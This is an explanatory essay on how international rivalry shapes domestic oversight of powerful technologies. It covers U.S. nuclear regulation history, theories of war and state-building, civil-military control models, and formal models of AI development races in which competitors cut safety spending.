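# How international rivalry affects domestic oversight of powerful technologies

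## What oversight and rivalry mean, and why their relation is disputed

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. federal government a near-monopoly on atomic energy. In 1954 Congress reversed this policy by opening the field to private companies, and it made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. Fear of the Soviet Union, the main rival, helped to produce both laws. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace both to "the same Cold War calculations". In 1946 officials wanted to keep the technology secret and build weapons with it. By 1954 they also worried that the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power, and that countries short of energy would then move closer to Moscow.

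International rivalry is competition between states for military, economic or technological advantage. Domestic oversight is the power of a country's own institutions to examine, constrain or stop those who develop or use a technology. Scholars disagree about whether rivalry strengthens or weakens that power, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) documents politicians in Washington and Beijing who describe AI as a contest their country must not lose. Scholars disagree partly because "oversight" covers several activities, some of which can increase while others decrease.

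### Three kinds of oversight

Public-safety oversight protects people from accidents and harm. It includes licensing, testing before release, and liability (the duty to pay for damage one has caused). For example, a new car has to meet a crash standard before it goes on sale.

Security control uses secrecy, export licences and state ownership to keep a technology away from rivals and available to the state. For example, an engineering firm may need a government permit to ship night-vision equipment abroad. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that in April 2025 Washington banned exports of the H20, a processor that the American chip designer Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. Washington was worried about what China might do with the chip, not about whether it was safe to use.

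Democratic accountability is the ability of legislatures, courts, the press and the public to check what the government itself does with a technology. A member of parliament exercises it by making a minister explain why the police bought a facial-recognition system. Legislators can use this power to push for speed as well as caution. From 1946 Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy whose job was to make "continuing studies" of the government's atomic agency, according to Stanford University's catalogue record *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. In the mid-1950s, according to Walker and Wellock, the committee used its position to press the agency to develop reactors faster.

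The same law can strengthen one of these and weaken another. *Public Law 703* (1954), the act of Congress that opened the nuclear industry, relaxed security control by ending the government's monopoly on technical data, though it kept penalties for disclosing the most sensitive data. It also created reactor licences that the regulator could revoke, and provided for hearings and judicial review. There is therefore no single answer to whether American oversight of atomic energy got stronger in 1954.

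### Frontier AI, regulation and voluntary commitments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about biology, and this range makes its hazards hard to list in advance. Private companies build most of these models, so a government that wants to constrain the technology has to constrain the companies.

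A state can oversee a technology through regulation, meaning binding rules with penalties for those who break them. It can also ask companies for voluntary commitments, which they have no legal duty to keep. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) draws this line between hard and soft regulation. Hard regulation has precise obligations, sanctions for non-compliance, and procedures for monitoring and enforcement. Soft regulation consists of guidelines or codes of conduct that the state encourages but does not enforce. A state can also act less directly, by influencing how much power private firms hold in the AI industry and how widely that power is spread. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) treats this approach as separate from regulation.

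American governments have relied on soft, voluntary oversight under two very different presidents. In September 2023 eight companies joined seven others in making safety promises, which the White House described as "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 29 September 2026 leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and that President Trump called it "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the measures expected of developers: internal controls that track what models can do in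 sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to verify them, and an independent board committee to supervise the work.

The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make the promises easier for outsiders to check, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, so this remains soft regulation by Johansen and Kruck's definition.

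### Three forms of rivalry

Writers on AI often treat competition between states and competition between companies as the same thing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "AI developers or state-like actors" in a single definition of competitive dynamics. This is sometimes fair, because where commercial AI firms have a large role in defence and national security, a company's lead is also its government's. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, calls the growth of this role "patriotic tech". But companies in the same country also compete with each other for customers and investors, and would do so without a foreign rival. A national law can keep them from competing at the expense of safety because it binds them all at once, though it has much less effect on a laboratory in another country.

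Governments also compete for industrial investment and jobs, often by loosening rules, and their competitors may well be allies. The EU presents its recent turn towards deregulation as a boost to competitiveness, although analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) think Europe's real obstacles are underfunding, fragmented markets and dependence on infrastructure from outside the EU. Even governments that are not hostile to each other can enter a race to the bottom, in which each weakens its rules in turn to avoid disadvantaging its own industry.

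In practice, people appeal to several of these rivalries at once. Abiri quotes a 2025 submission to the US government in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote about China's progress on powerful AI, warned that energy shortages might force American developers to relocate overseas, and said that authoritarian regimes were already courting these developers. Anthropic was appealing to both military competition and competition for industry, and it also has competitors of its own.

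### The two predictions

The older prediction is that a dangerous rival makes the state stronger at home. "War makes states", Tilly (1985) wrote in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. He argued that rulers in early modern Europe fought to hold off their competitors and had to tax to pay for it. To tax regularly, they needed officials who could reach ordinary people, and they had to disarm the local lords who might resist, as Richelieu began to do in France in the 1620s by destroying the castles of rebel nobles. Hardly any of these rulers meant to create a national state, but their wars produced one. Tilly acknowledged that the essay contained "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so its argument is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

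In a modern version of this idea, Johansen and Kruck expect policymakers to invest heavily in the state's own technical capacity and to tolerate less independence among private experts when geopolitical competition is strong. Their subject is military innovation, so extending the idea to safety requires a further argument. The best one is that fear of a rival gives officials an accepted reason to look inside private laboratories, and that once they hold the records and employ the inspectors, they can use both to prevent accidents. The 1946 Act provides some support for this. Congress wrote it mainly for military ends, but it also forbade the new atomic agency from distributing nuclear material to anyone not equipped to observe the agency's safety standards.

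The opposite prediction, that racing erodes safety, is based on the reward for finishing first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team then has reason to win "by skimping on safety precautions if need be". The argument is strong because it holds even if every team cares about safety and would prefer that they all slow down. Each will still cut corners if losing looks worse than a somewhat higher chance of disaster.

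Some behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simplified two-player race made players more likely to choose the unsafe option, though players in a game have little at stake. The theory does not make racing inevitable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a common danger race forever if the risk is low and do not race at all if it is high. Whether competitors race therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous they believe the technology to be.

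Those models concern developers, while the "Regulation Sacrifice" concerns governments. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief in 2025 when he announced a hearing on the AI race, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

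The two predictions conflict less often than their advocates suppose. A government that fears a rival may tighten export licensing and abandon pre-release testing at the same time, so that each prediction is right about a different kind of oversight. They do conflict over public-safety oversight, because a state that has gained power might use it to carry out inspections or might drop them to save time. The effect on democratic accountability is harder to predict from either side. Tilly held that popular resistance forced Europe's war-making rulers to accept limits on their own conduct, which would make accountability a by-product of threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, by contrast, that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

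### What would count as evidence

A claim that oversight has become stronger or weaker should rest on observable evidence. The easiest evidence to find is the laws that a legislature passed or dropped, and comparing drafts can show what changed. Abiri notes that in China's 2023 rules for generative AI, officials kept strict content requirements and security assessments but removed the draft's blanket licensing.

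A statute can go unused, so it matters more what powers an overseer has, such as demanding documents, entering a site, imposing a fine or halting a release. Those powers mean little without the staff and budget to use them. The overseer's record of inspections and refusals also matters, and the refusals are the most telling. A regulator that has never refused a licence may have had careful applicants or may be unwilling to refuse, and finding out which requires reading the case files. Much the same measures work for security control, such as the number of export licences denied. For democratic accountability, the equivalents are documents released under court order or programmes that legislators cut after a hearing.

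The best evidence that threat builds authority would be new powers and staff that officials gained after an external shock and then used for safety. The best evidence that racing erodes safety would be tests that developers shortened as a competitor got closer, or rules that officials dropped because of the rival.

In both cases, researchers also have to ask what would have happened without the rival. They can't observe this directly, so they look for comparisons, such as a similar technology with no foreign competitor, or a moment when the threat changed suddenly and little else did. Johansen and Kruck use process tracing, which follows a sequence of decisions through the record to see which considerations influenced the people who made them. The method suits the problem, but their evidence covers only autonomous weapons in the United States.

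### Why a rival's presence proves nothing

Constant rivalry cannot by itself explain changes in policy. The Soviet Union was America's adversary in 1946, 1954 and 1974, but in 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and moved regulation into a separate body, as historians at the Department of Energy (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe in a book. Chip policy has changed faster, though China was as much a rival in October 2025 as it was in April, when the H20 ban was imposed. Within months of the ban, Phenomenal World (2025) reported, the administration had changed its export policy so abruptly, and in such a conciliatory direction, that some China hawks assumed it wanted concessions in trade talks.

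Lobbying is one of the other forces that affect oversight. In 1953 private firms told Congress that they could make no progress without access to restricted nuclear data, and Walker and Wellock judge that the 1954 law largely satisfied them. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state-level AI rules could harm both competitiveness and national security, while Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests. That may be right, but rivalry can also strengthen lobbying. One expert in the survey of 272 argued that race dynamics directly increase lobbying for deregulation. A foreign competitor also gives a company that already wanted lighter rules a better argument for them, which makes it hard to tell how much of the outcome is due to rivalry.

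Ideology also affects what people think the state should do about foreign rivals. In 1956 two Democrats in Congress proposed that the government build six pilot reactors, and their supporters warned that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had the same rivals in view but wanted private firms to lead, in keeping with "the American free enterprise system".

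Johansen and Kruck argue that when private firms make fast and disruptive advances, officials lack the knowledge to direct them and incline towards soft regulation, even while geopolitical competition draws them towards tighter control. Accidents can also prompt oversight. Basu describes the 2026 accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, but also reports that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The failures may explain why the accord exists and the rivalry why it is so light, but the one-page text doesn't show whether this is so.

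A speech that cites a foreign threat is mainly evidence that the politician expects the argument to persuade, and Tilly thought that governments commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" such threats. Intentions are hardest to establish for China. Abiri concedes that policy deliberation in Beijing is hard to observe, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and successive revisions of the rules, whereas in Washington they can at least read the hearings and the companies' submissions.

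## How external threats enlarge and discipline state authority

The prediction that a dangerous rival strengthens the state at home comes mainly from the history of European warfare. In *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (Hintze, 2006), the Spanish translation of a 1906 lecture, Otto Hintze, a German historian of public administration, examined how armies and states had changed each other. He thought that states began as military organisations and that their civil institutions grew out of war. He also thought that the kind of threat mattered. Prussia had land borders to defend and built a standing army that influenced the whole of society. England could rely on its navy, which is of little use against people at home, and kept a strong parliament.

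### From threat to lasting institutions

In Tilly's account, rulers facing an armed competitor could borrow quickly, but they then needed regular taxes to repay the debt. After losing Milan in 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent interest. Debts grew, and by 1715 the French crown owed about eighteen years' revenue. To keep paying, rulers built tax offices, courts and police, which remained when the war ended.

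People who supply rulers with money and men can also ask for something in return. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Social classes that lent money or provided technical services received protection against their rivals. These agreements later constrained rulers, because courts could rule against them and lenders could withdraw credit.

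Wars left more state organisation behind when they were harder to finance. Prussia, with its small population, built an immense bureaucracy to try to match the armies of larger neighbours. England could tax a rich commercial economy and managed with a relatively small fiscal apparatus.

In Tilly's account, external threat makes a state accountable only when it forces the state to depend on its citizens' resources. Tilly thought that many states formed by decolonisation had never had to bargain with their citizens in this way, because foreign patrons supplied their weapons and expertise, and that their armies came to overshadow every other institution. Drawing on Tilly's later work, Kuehn and Levy (2021) similarly argue in *Mobilizing Force* that an army funded by its own businesses or by foreign sources has less reason to obey an elected government.

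### Powers that outlive a crisis

Taxes raised for war rarely fell back to their old level afterwards. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly cites research showing that such jumps set a new floor for peacetime revenue and spending. Some economists call this a ratchet effect.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government expands abruptly in a war or depression and afterwards gives up some, but not all, of its new powers. Spending figures capture only part of this, because a crisis also leaves behind legal precedents, experienced officials and a public used to intervention. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime, in 1933, to close the country's banks during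 a financial panic.

This makes it more plausible that officials would use security powers for safety, though they could equally use them for something else or let them lapse. Expanded state authority can also shrink again, as it did in 1954, when Congress ended the government's atomic monopoly.

### The garrison state

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, feared in 1941 that prolonged danger would enlarge the state and hand it to "specialists in violence", meaning soldiers and others skilled in using force. Elites could then present the erosion of democracy as necessary for survival, and society would reorganise itself around preparation for war. Lasswell called the result the garrison state. He wrote that "only the iron heel of protracted military crisis" could subdue civilian influences.

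The United States then confronted the Soviet Union for four decades without becoming a garrison state. *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, attributes this to Americans' suspicion of central power, a constitution that divided it, and the many organised interests that stood to lose from higher taxes, conscription or industrial planning. Congress refused President Truman's request for universal military training. The government came to buy most of its weapons from private companies instead of making them in its own arsenals, and it stopped drafting young men in 1973. Friedberg thought these limits helped the United States outlast its rival because they kept the military burden on its economy bearable.

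In 1956, Lewis Strauss preferred private reactors to government ones, which fits this account well. His preference also suggests that a rival does not determine how much power a state gains, because the same Soviet threat could have supported a much larger gain. But a government that leaves the work to private firms depends on their knowledge, which is one half of the competence–control trade-off.

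### Desch's four combinations of threat

Friedberg explained why Lasswell's prediction failed in one country. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, argued that it was wrong in general, and that foreign threats usually make an army easier for civilians to control. He started from the end of the Cold War, when he thought civilian control weakened in both the United States and Russia. If danger empowers generals, control should have become firmer. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski had suggested why it might weaken, writing that soldiers with no war to fight or prepare for "will be tempted to interfere in politics".

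Desch measures civilian control of the military by who wins when civilian leaders and officers disagree. Control is firm if the civilians usually prevail and weak if the officers do, with a coup as the extreme case. He then classifies the threats a country faces from abroad and from within as high or low. An internal threat matters most when it endangers the army's own budget, autonomy, cohesion or survival.

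| External threat | Internal threat | Predicted civilian control | Desch's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Good | United States 1941–45 and 1948–89; Soviet Union 1955–86; Japan 1945; Argentina and Brazil from 1982 |
| Low | High | Worst | Argentina 1966–72 and 1976–82; Brazil 1964–74; Chile 1973–78 |
| Low | Low | Mixed | United States 1945–47 and from 1989; Russia from 1991; Argentina 1955–66; Brazil 1961–64 and 1974–82; Chile 1970–73 and from 1978; Japan 1922–32 |
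| High | High | Poor | Germany 1914–18; Japan 1932–45; France 1954–62; Soviet Union 1986–91 |

Civilian control of the military should be firmest when a state faces a foreign enemy but no serious trouble at home. The foreign threat tends to bring leaders with national security experience to power, and civilian institutions rally behind them. It also unites the army's factions and turns their attention abroad. Civilians can then use what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called objective control, letting officers run technical military matters in return for obedience on political ones. Officers with the resources for their foreign mission have little reason to interfere in politics at home.

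When the danger is mostly internal, the same processes weaken civilian control. Leaders pay less attention to defence, and rival politicians seek the army's help against each other. If state and society both threaten the army, it unites against them, and the likely result is military rule, as in Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

The theory predicts much less about the other two combinations. When external and internal threats are both low, civilians and the army are each likely to be divided, so disputes arise between coalitions that include both, and coordination is more of a problem than disobedience. When both threats are serious, officers may refrain from seizing power because doing so could lose them the war, but they may also decide that the enemy at home matters more. Here Desch turns to military doctrine, the army's ideas about which forces to use, how and where. Doctrine should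 support civilian control if it focuses on enemies abroad and weaken it if it focuses on enemies at home.

That concedes a lot, because 13 of Desch's 23 cases fall under these two combinations. In addition, officers and politicians choose doctrine themselves. Kuehn and Levy argue that it follows from a country's wider political culture, and if so, it cannot be a separate explanation.

Their larger objection is that the size of a threat depends on how politicians, officers and journalists interpret it, and a society may or may not come to see force as the normal response. In Kuehn and Levy's comparison, Israel, South Korea, the United States and Japan all face mainly external threats, but of these four they classify only Japan as not having militarised. Desch accepts that perception is what counts, but thinks an overwhelming threat leaves less room for interpretation. This is plausible in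 a war, but it helps less with a peacetime contest over technology, where people can disagree for years about how far ahead the rival is.

### Why a strong army might stay loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, used a formal model to show that a greater threat to a government does not necessarily raise the risk of a coup. The dilemma in their title is that a government facing a greater threat needs a stronger army, but an army strong enough to protect it is also strong enough to overthrow it. However, a general who seizes power must then face the same threat. When soldiers overthrew the president of Mali in 2012, for example, the state still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion.

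In the model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him an army. The army's strength, *s*, is its resources multiplied by the general's competence. The ruler's guard has strength 1 and the external threat has strength *T*. The general beats the guard with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the external threat with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). If he stays loyal and the state survives, he keeps a benefit *b*, his share of the existing order. If he stages a coup and wins both fights, he gets 1, the full value of ruling, but a coup reduces his payoff by *c* whether or not it succeeds.

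Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*), while a coup is worth *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*. Setting loyalty to be worth at least as much as a coup and rearranging gives the condition under which the general stays loyal:

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)]

Suppose that *b* is 0.25, *c* is 0.30 and the army's strength is 4. Against a threat of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup is worth 0.34, so he rebels. Against a threat of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup is worth 0.10, so he stays loyal. The stronger threat reduces the value of holding power but doesn't change the cost of seizing it.

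This supports Desch's claim that a grave threat can restrain an army. But McMahon and Slantchev also show that coups do not happen if the ruler knows how large the threat is. When the threat is smaller, the ruler can keep the army too weak to gain from rebellion, though this weakens the defence. Their main criticism of Desch is therefore that the size of the threat cannot explain why some armies rebel. They also see no clear reason why foreign and domestic threats should have such different effects. In their model, "external" means external to the government, so it covers rebels as well as foreign armies.

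In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the danger of a coup comes from uncertainty about an external threat, when the general knows its size and the ruler has to guess. If the ruler thinks the threat is probably small, she provides a small army, which stays loyal but may lose to a strong enemy. If she thinks it is probably large, she provides a bigger army, and the general turns on her if the threat proves to be small. McMahon and Slantchev point to research that finds fewer coups during wars and international crises, when both the ruler and the general can see the threat. Their model fits this pattern, but so do simpler explanations, such as soldiers at the front having fewer opportunities to plot.

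The model's results do not apply directly to AI companies, which do not command armies, but the problem of private information might. A government that relies on developers to judge how close a foreign competitor is could give them more freedom than the real danger warrants, and it would have trouble discovering the mistake.

### State-building in the competition over AI

In *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, Wang (2025) applied the theory of state formation to AI. Wang replaced war with competition over "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build AI systems with its own infrastructure, data, workers and companies. Wang argues that political leaders who see sharper competition invest more in the state through four capacities. Extractive capacity raises money, data and other resources. Coercive capacity directs industry and society by non-market means. Delivery capacity coordinates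 the people involved and provides research networks and training. Informational capacity gathers the knowledge policymakers need.

Wang compared four countries using official documents and speeches from 2017 onwards, and rated each capacity.

| Capacity | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
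| Delivery | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Informational | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The United States named China a strategic competitor in 2017 and between 2022 and 2024 restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models. France has worried about American and Chinese dominance since at least 2018, but it has no single declared rival and has relied more on regulation and public investment. Brazil has no significant rival, and its government first linked AI to national sovereignty in 2024, when it set out a plan worth about $4 billion. Singapore's leaders described the country as "a tiny little island with no natural resources" and treated AI as a matter of national survival, which is surprising because writers on small states usually expect them to stay neutral or hedge.

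The contrast between the United States and Brazil fits the theory, but it would also appear if rich countries with large technology industries spent more on AI. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened the state, so the comparison cannot show what happens where leaders see no competition. Wang also counts official statements about rivalry as part of the evidence for capacity, so the measures of rivalry and capacity are likely to rise together. Some of the ratings are generous too. The American score for extraction includes the $500 billion Stargate project, a venture led by companies such as OpenAI and SoftBank, and an announcement of private investment is weak evidence that the state can raise resources. The study is best read as showing that new state programmes and the language of rivalry have spread together.

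State authority grew in several forms. The United States' coercive powers are largely export restrictions, which are security controls. Several new efforts to gather information about AI could support public-safety oversight: France created an institute for evaluating AI models in 2025, Singapore launched a testing initiative called AI Verify, and Brazil planned a national centre for algorithmic transparency. Governments also used their authority to promote companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said President Macron personally stepped in to help the French developer Mistral AI reach a partnership with Nvidia. A government that promotes a company may find it awkward to inspect that company as well.

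### Overseeing companies and being overseen

None of this research fully measures oversight. Desch examines whether civilian leaders can get the army to do what they want, not whether what they want is wise. During the Vietnam War, the American military obeyed its orders despite grave reservations, so firm civilian control did not prevent a disastrous outcome. Similarly, more authority over AI developers would let officials do more about safety, such as requiring longer testing, but wouldn't give them a reason to do it. A government with complete authority could instead order developers to release a model early because a foreign competitor had just released one.

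The inference from authority to democratic accountability is weaker still. Desch remarks that an assertive legislature is likely to dilute the executive's authority and so weaken civilian control. By that measure, a Congress that questions the president's defence policy is a problem, although democratic accountability requires such questioning. Kuehn and Levy define control more broadly. Horizontal control includes the executive's direction of the army and the checks that legislators and judges place on the executive. Vertical control ties military decisions to citizens through elections, the press and civil society. A foreign threat could give the executive more control over its experts while making it harder for legislators, judges and citizens to check the executive, especially if secrecy keeps legislators from learning what officials are doing.

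Tilly's bargain is the main reason to hope that external threats would strengthen both state authority and the checks on it. Early modern rulers needed taxes and soldiers from very large numbers of people, who could resist, and Cold War presidents needed money and conscripts from Congress, which could refuse. A government that wants frontier AI chiefly needs chips, capital and expertise, and a small number of companies hold most of these. If Tilly's logic still applies, those companies are in the best position to demand concessions, and lighter regulation is an obvious one to ask for. Citizens can still vote and legislators still control public spending, but an AI programme needs no conscripts and, as long as private investors pay for it, little tax revenue, so legislators have less to withhold.

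## Why competitors in a race spend less on safety

The incentives that a race creates partly determine whether a government uses its authority over AI developers to promote safety or speed. Economists and other researchers have built formal models of how much safety competitors in a race will give up for speed. Most of these models are about companies, but the competitors could also be countries.

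### A race between two teams

Much of the later work builds on the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

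A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both know this. If both chose complete safety, A would win. But B could overtake A by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, and if enmity is 1 it would do so, because it gets nothing from A's success. A therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where B can no longer gain by undercutting it, since B could draw level only by giving up safety altogether. A still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

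If enmity is 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.6. B then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting A win and could get no more than 0.3 by undercutting A. The risk of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, A takes all of its risks because B is competing, even though B never wins.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*e* × *n*), again capped at 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and µ is the highest capability a team can have. The table shows the model's results for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

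| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because teams cut safety when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. Having more teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it will seldom face the results of its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from overtaking the others. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

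The finding about information does not always hold. Under Armstrong and colleagues' own formulas, public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage nearly settles who wins. Competitors who learn that they are far apart face less pressure to cut safety, and only those who learn that they are close cut it drastically.

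### How many competitors are too many

Each team's capability is fixed in the 2013 model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Money spent on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe is more likely when AGI arrives.

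When there are few firms in the model, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, but once their number passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it, though a sincere belief that their own company is the safest would also explain it.

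When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The danger falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but it grows if there are more. So a government that restricts computing power could make a race between two or three firms riskier.

Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different result about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity, which endangers all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Competition becomes dangerous as soon as there are two players, but further players make everyone less reckless. In the later model, each firm has its own safety budget, which competition can shrink, while in Polborn's all players face the same threshold. Whether AI companies should merge for the sake of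 safety therefore depends on which model AI resembles, and nobody knows that yet.

### When competitors choose to pause

Teams in these models decide once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent research on controlling AI or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

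The firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Under holding back, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that has fallen behind still races to catch up, while the leader goes only a certain distance beyond the threshold and then waits. Firms that are level pause until safety catches up, unless they are already too far above the threshold.

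Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race. If both keep to the safety threshold, which rises at half of full speed, their profits grow by only 5 per cent a year, but they face no risk. Racing is better for the pair only if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 per cent. Each firm has a further reason to race, because a lead would take profits from its rival. It may therefore race even when both would do better by holding back.

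Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater, or firms are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because if a firm's internal models become visible only after a delay, a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increased the danger. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model cannot respond to what they learn about a rival's conduct, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up. Openness should therefore help where competitors meet repeatedly and can change course, and governments are closer to this situation than to one with a single irreversible choice. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

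Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy a system too early or too late. Firms may rush to gain the advantage of being first, or wait to learn from rivals' experience with the system. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A slower pace leaves more time to learn how to make AI safe before the most dangerous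 models arrive.

The three laboratories hurry for two reasons. They are competing for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. They also share a hazard, since a catastrophe at one would destroy the value of all three. A laboratory that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner but considers only its own third of the added danger, because the other two bear the rest. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality.

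Gan expresses both forces as a hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories and Gan's figures, *Nr* is 0.75 per cent and the contest adds 7.5 per cent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule set one pace for all three, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25 per cent, because one of them would win the prize anyway and whoever set the rule would weigh the whole hazard.

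| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, with each laboratory counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Two forces create the gap in risk between racing and the common rule: the contest for the prize, and the externality, which is the danger a laboratory creates but ignores. The contest's share of the gap depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but if the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The contest's average share is 65 per cent. The share varies because the two forces multiply each other,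 as a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will also chase the prize harder.

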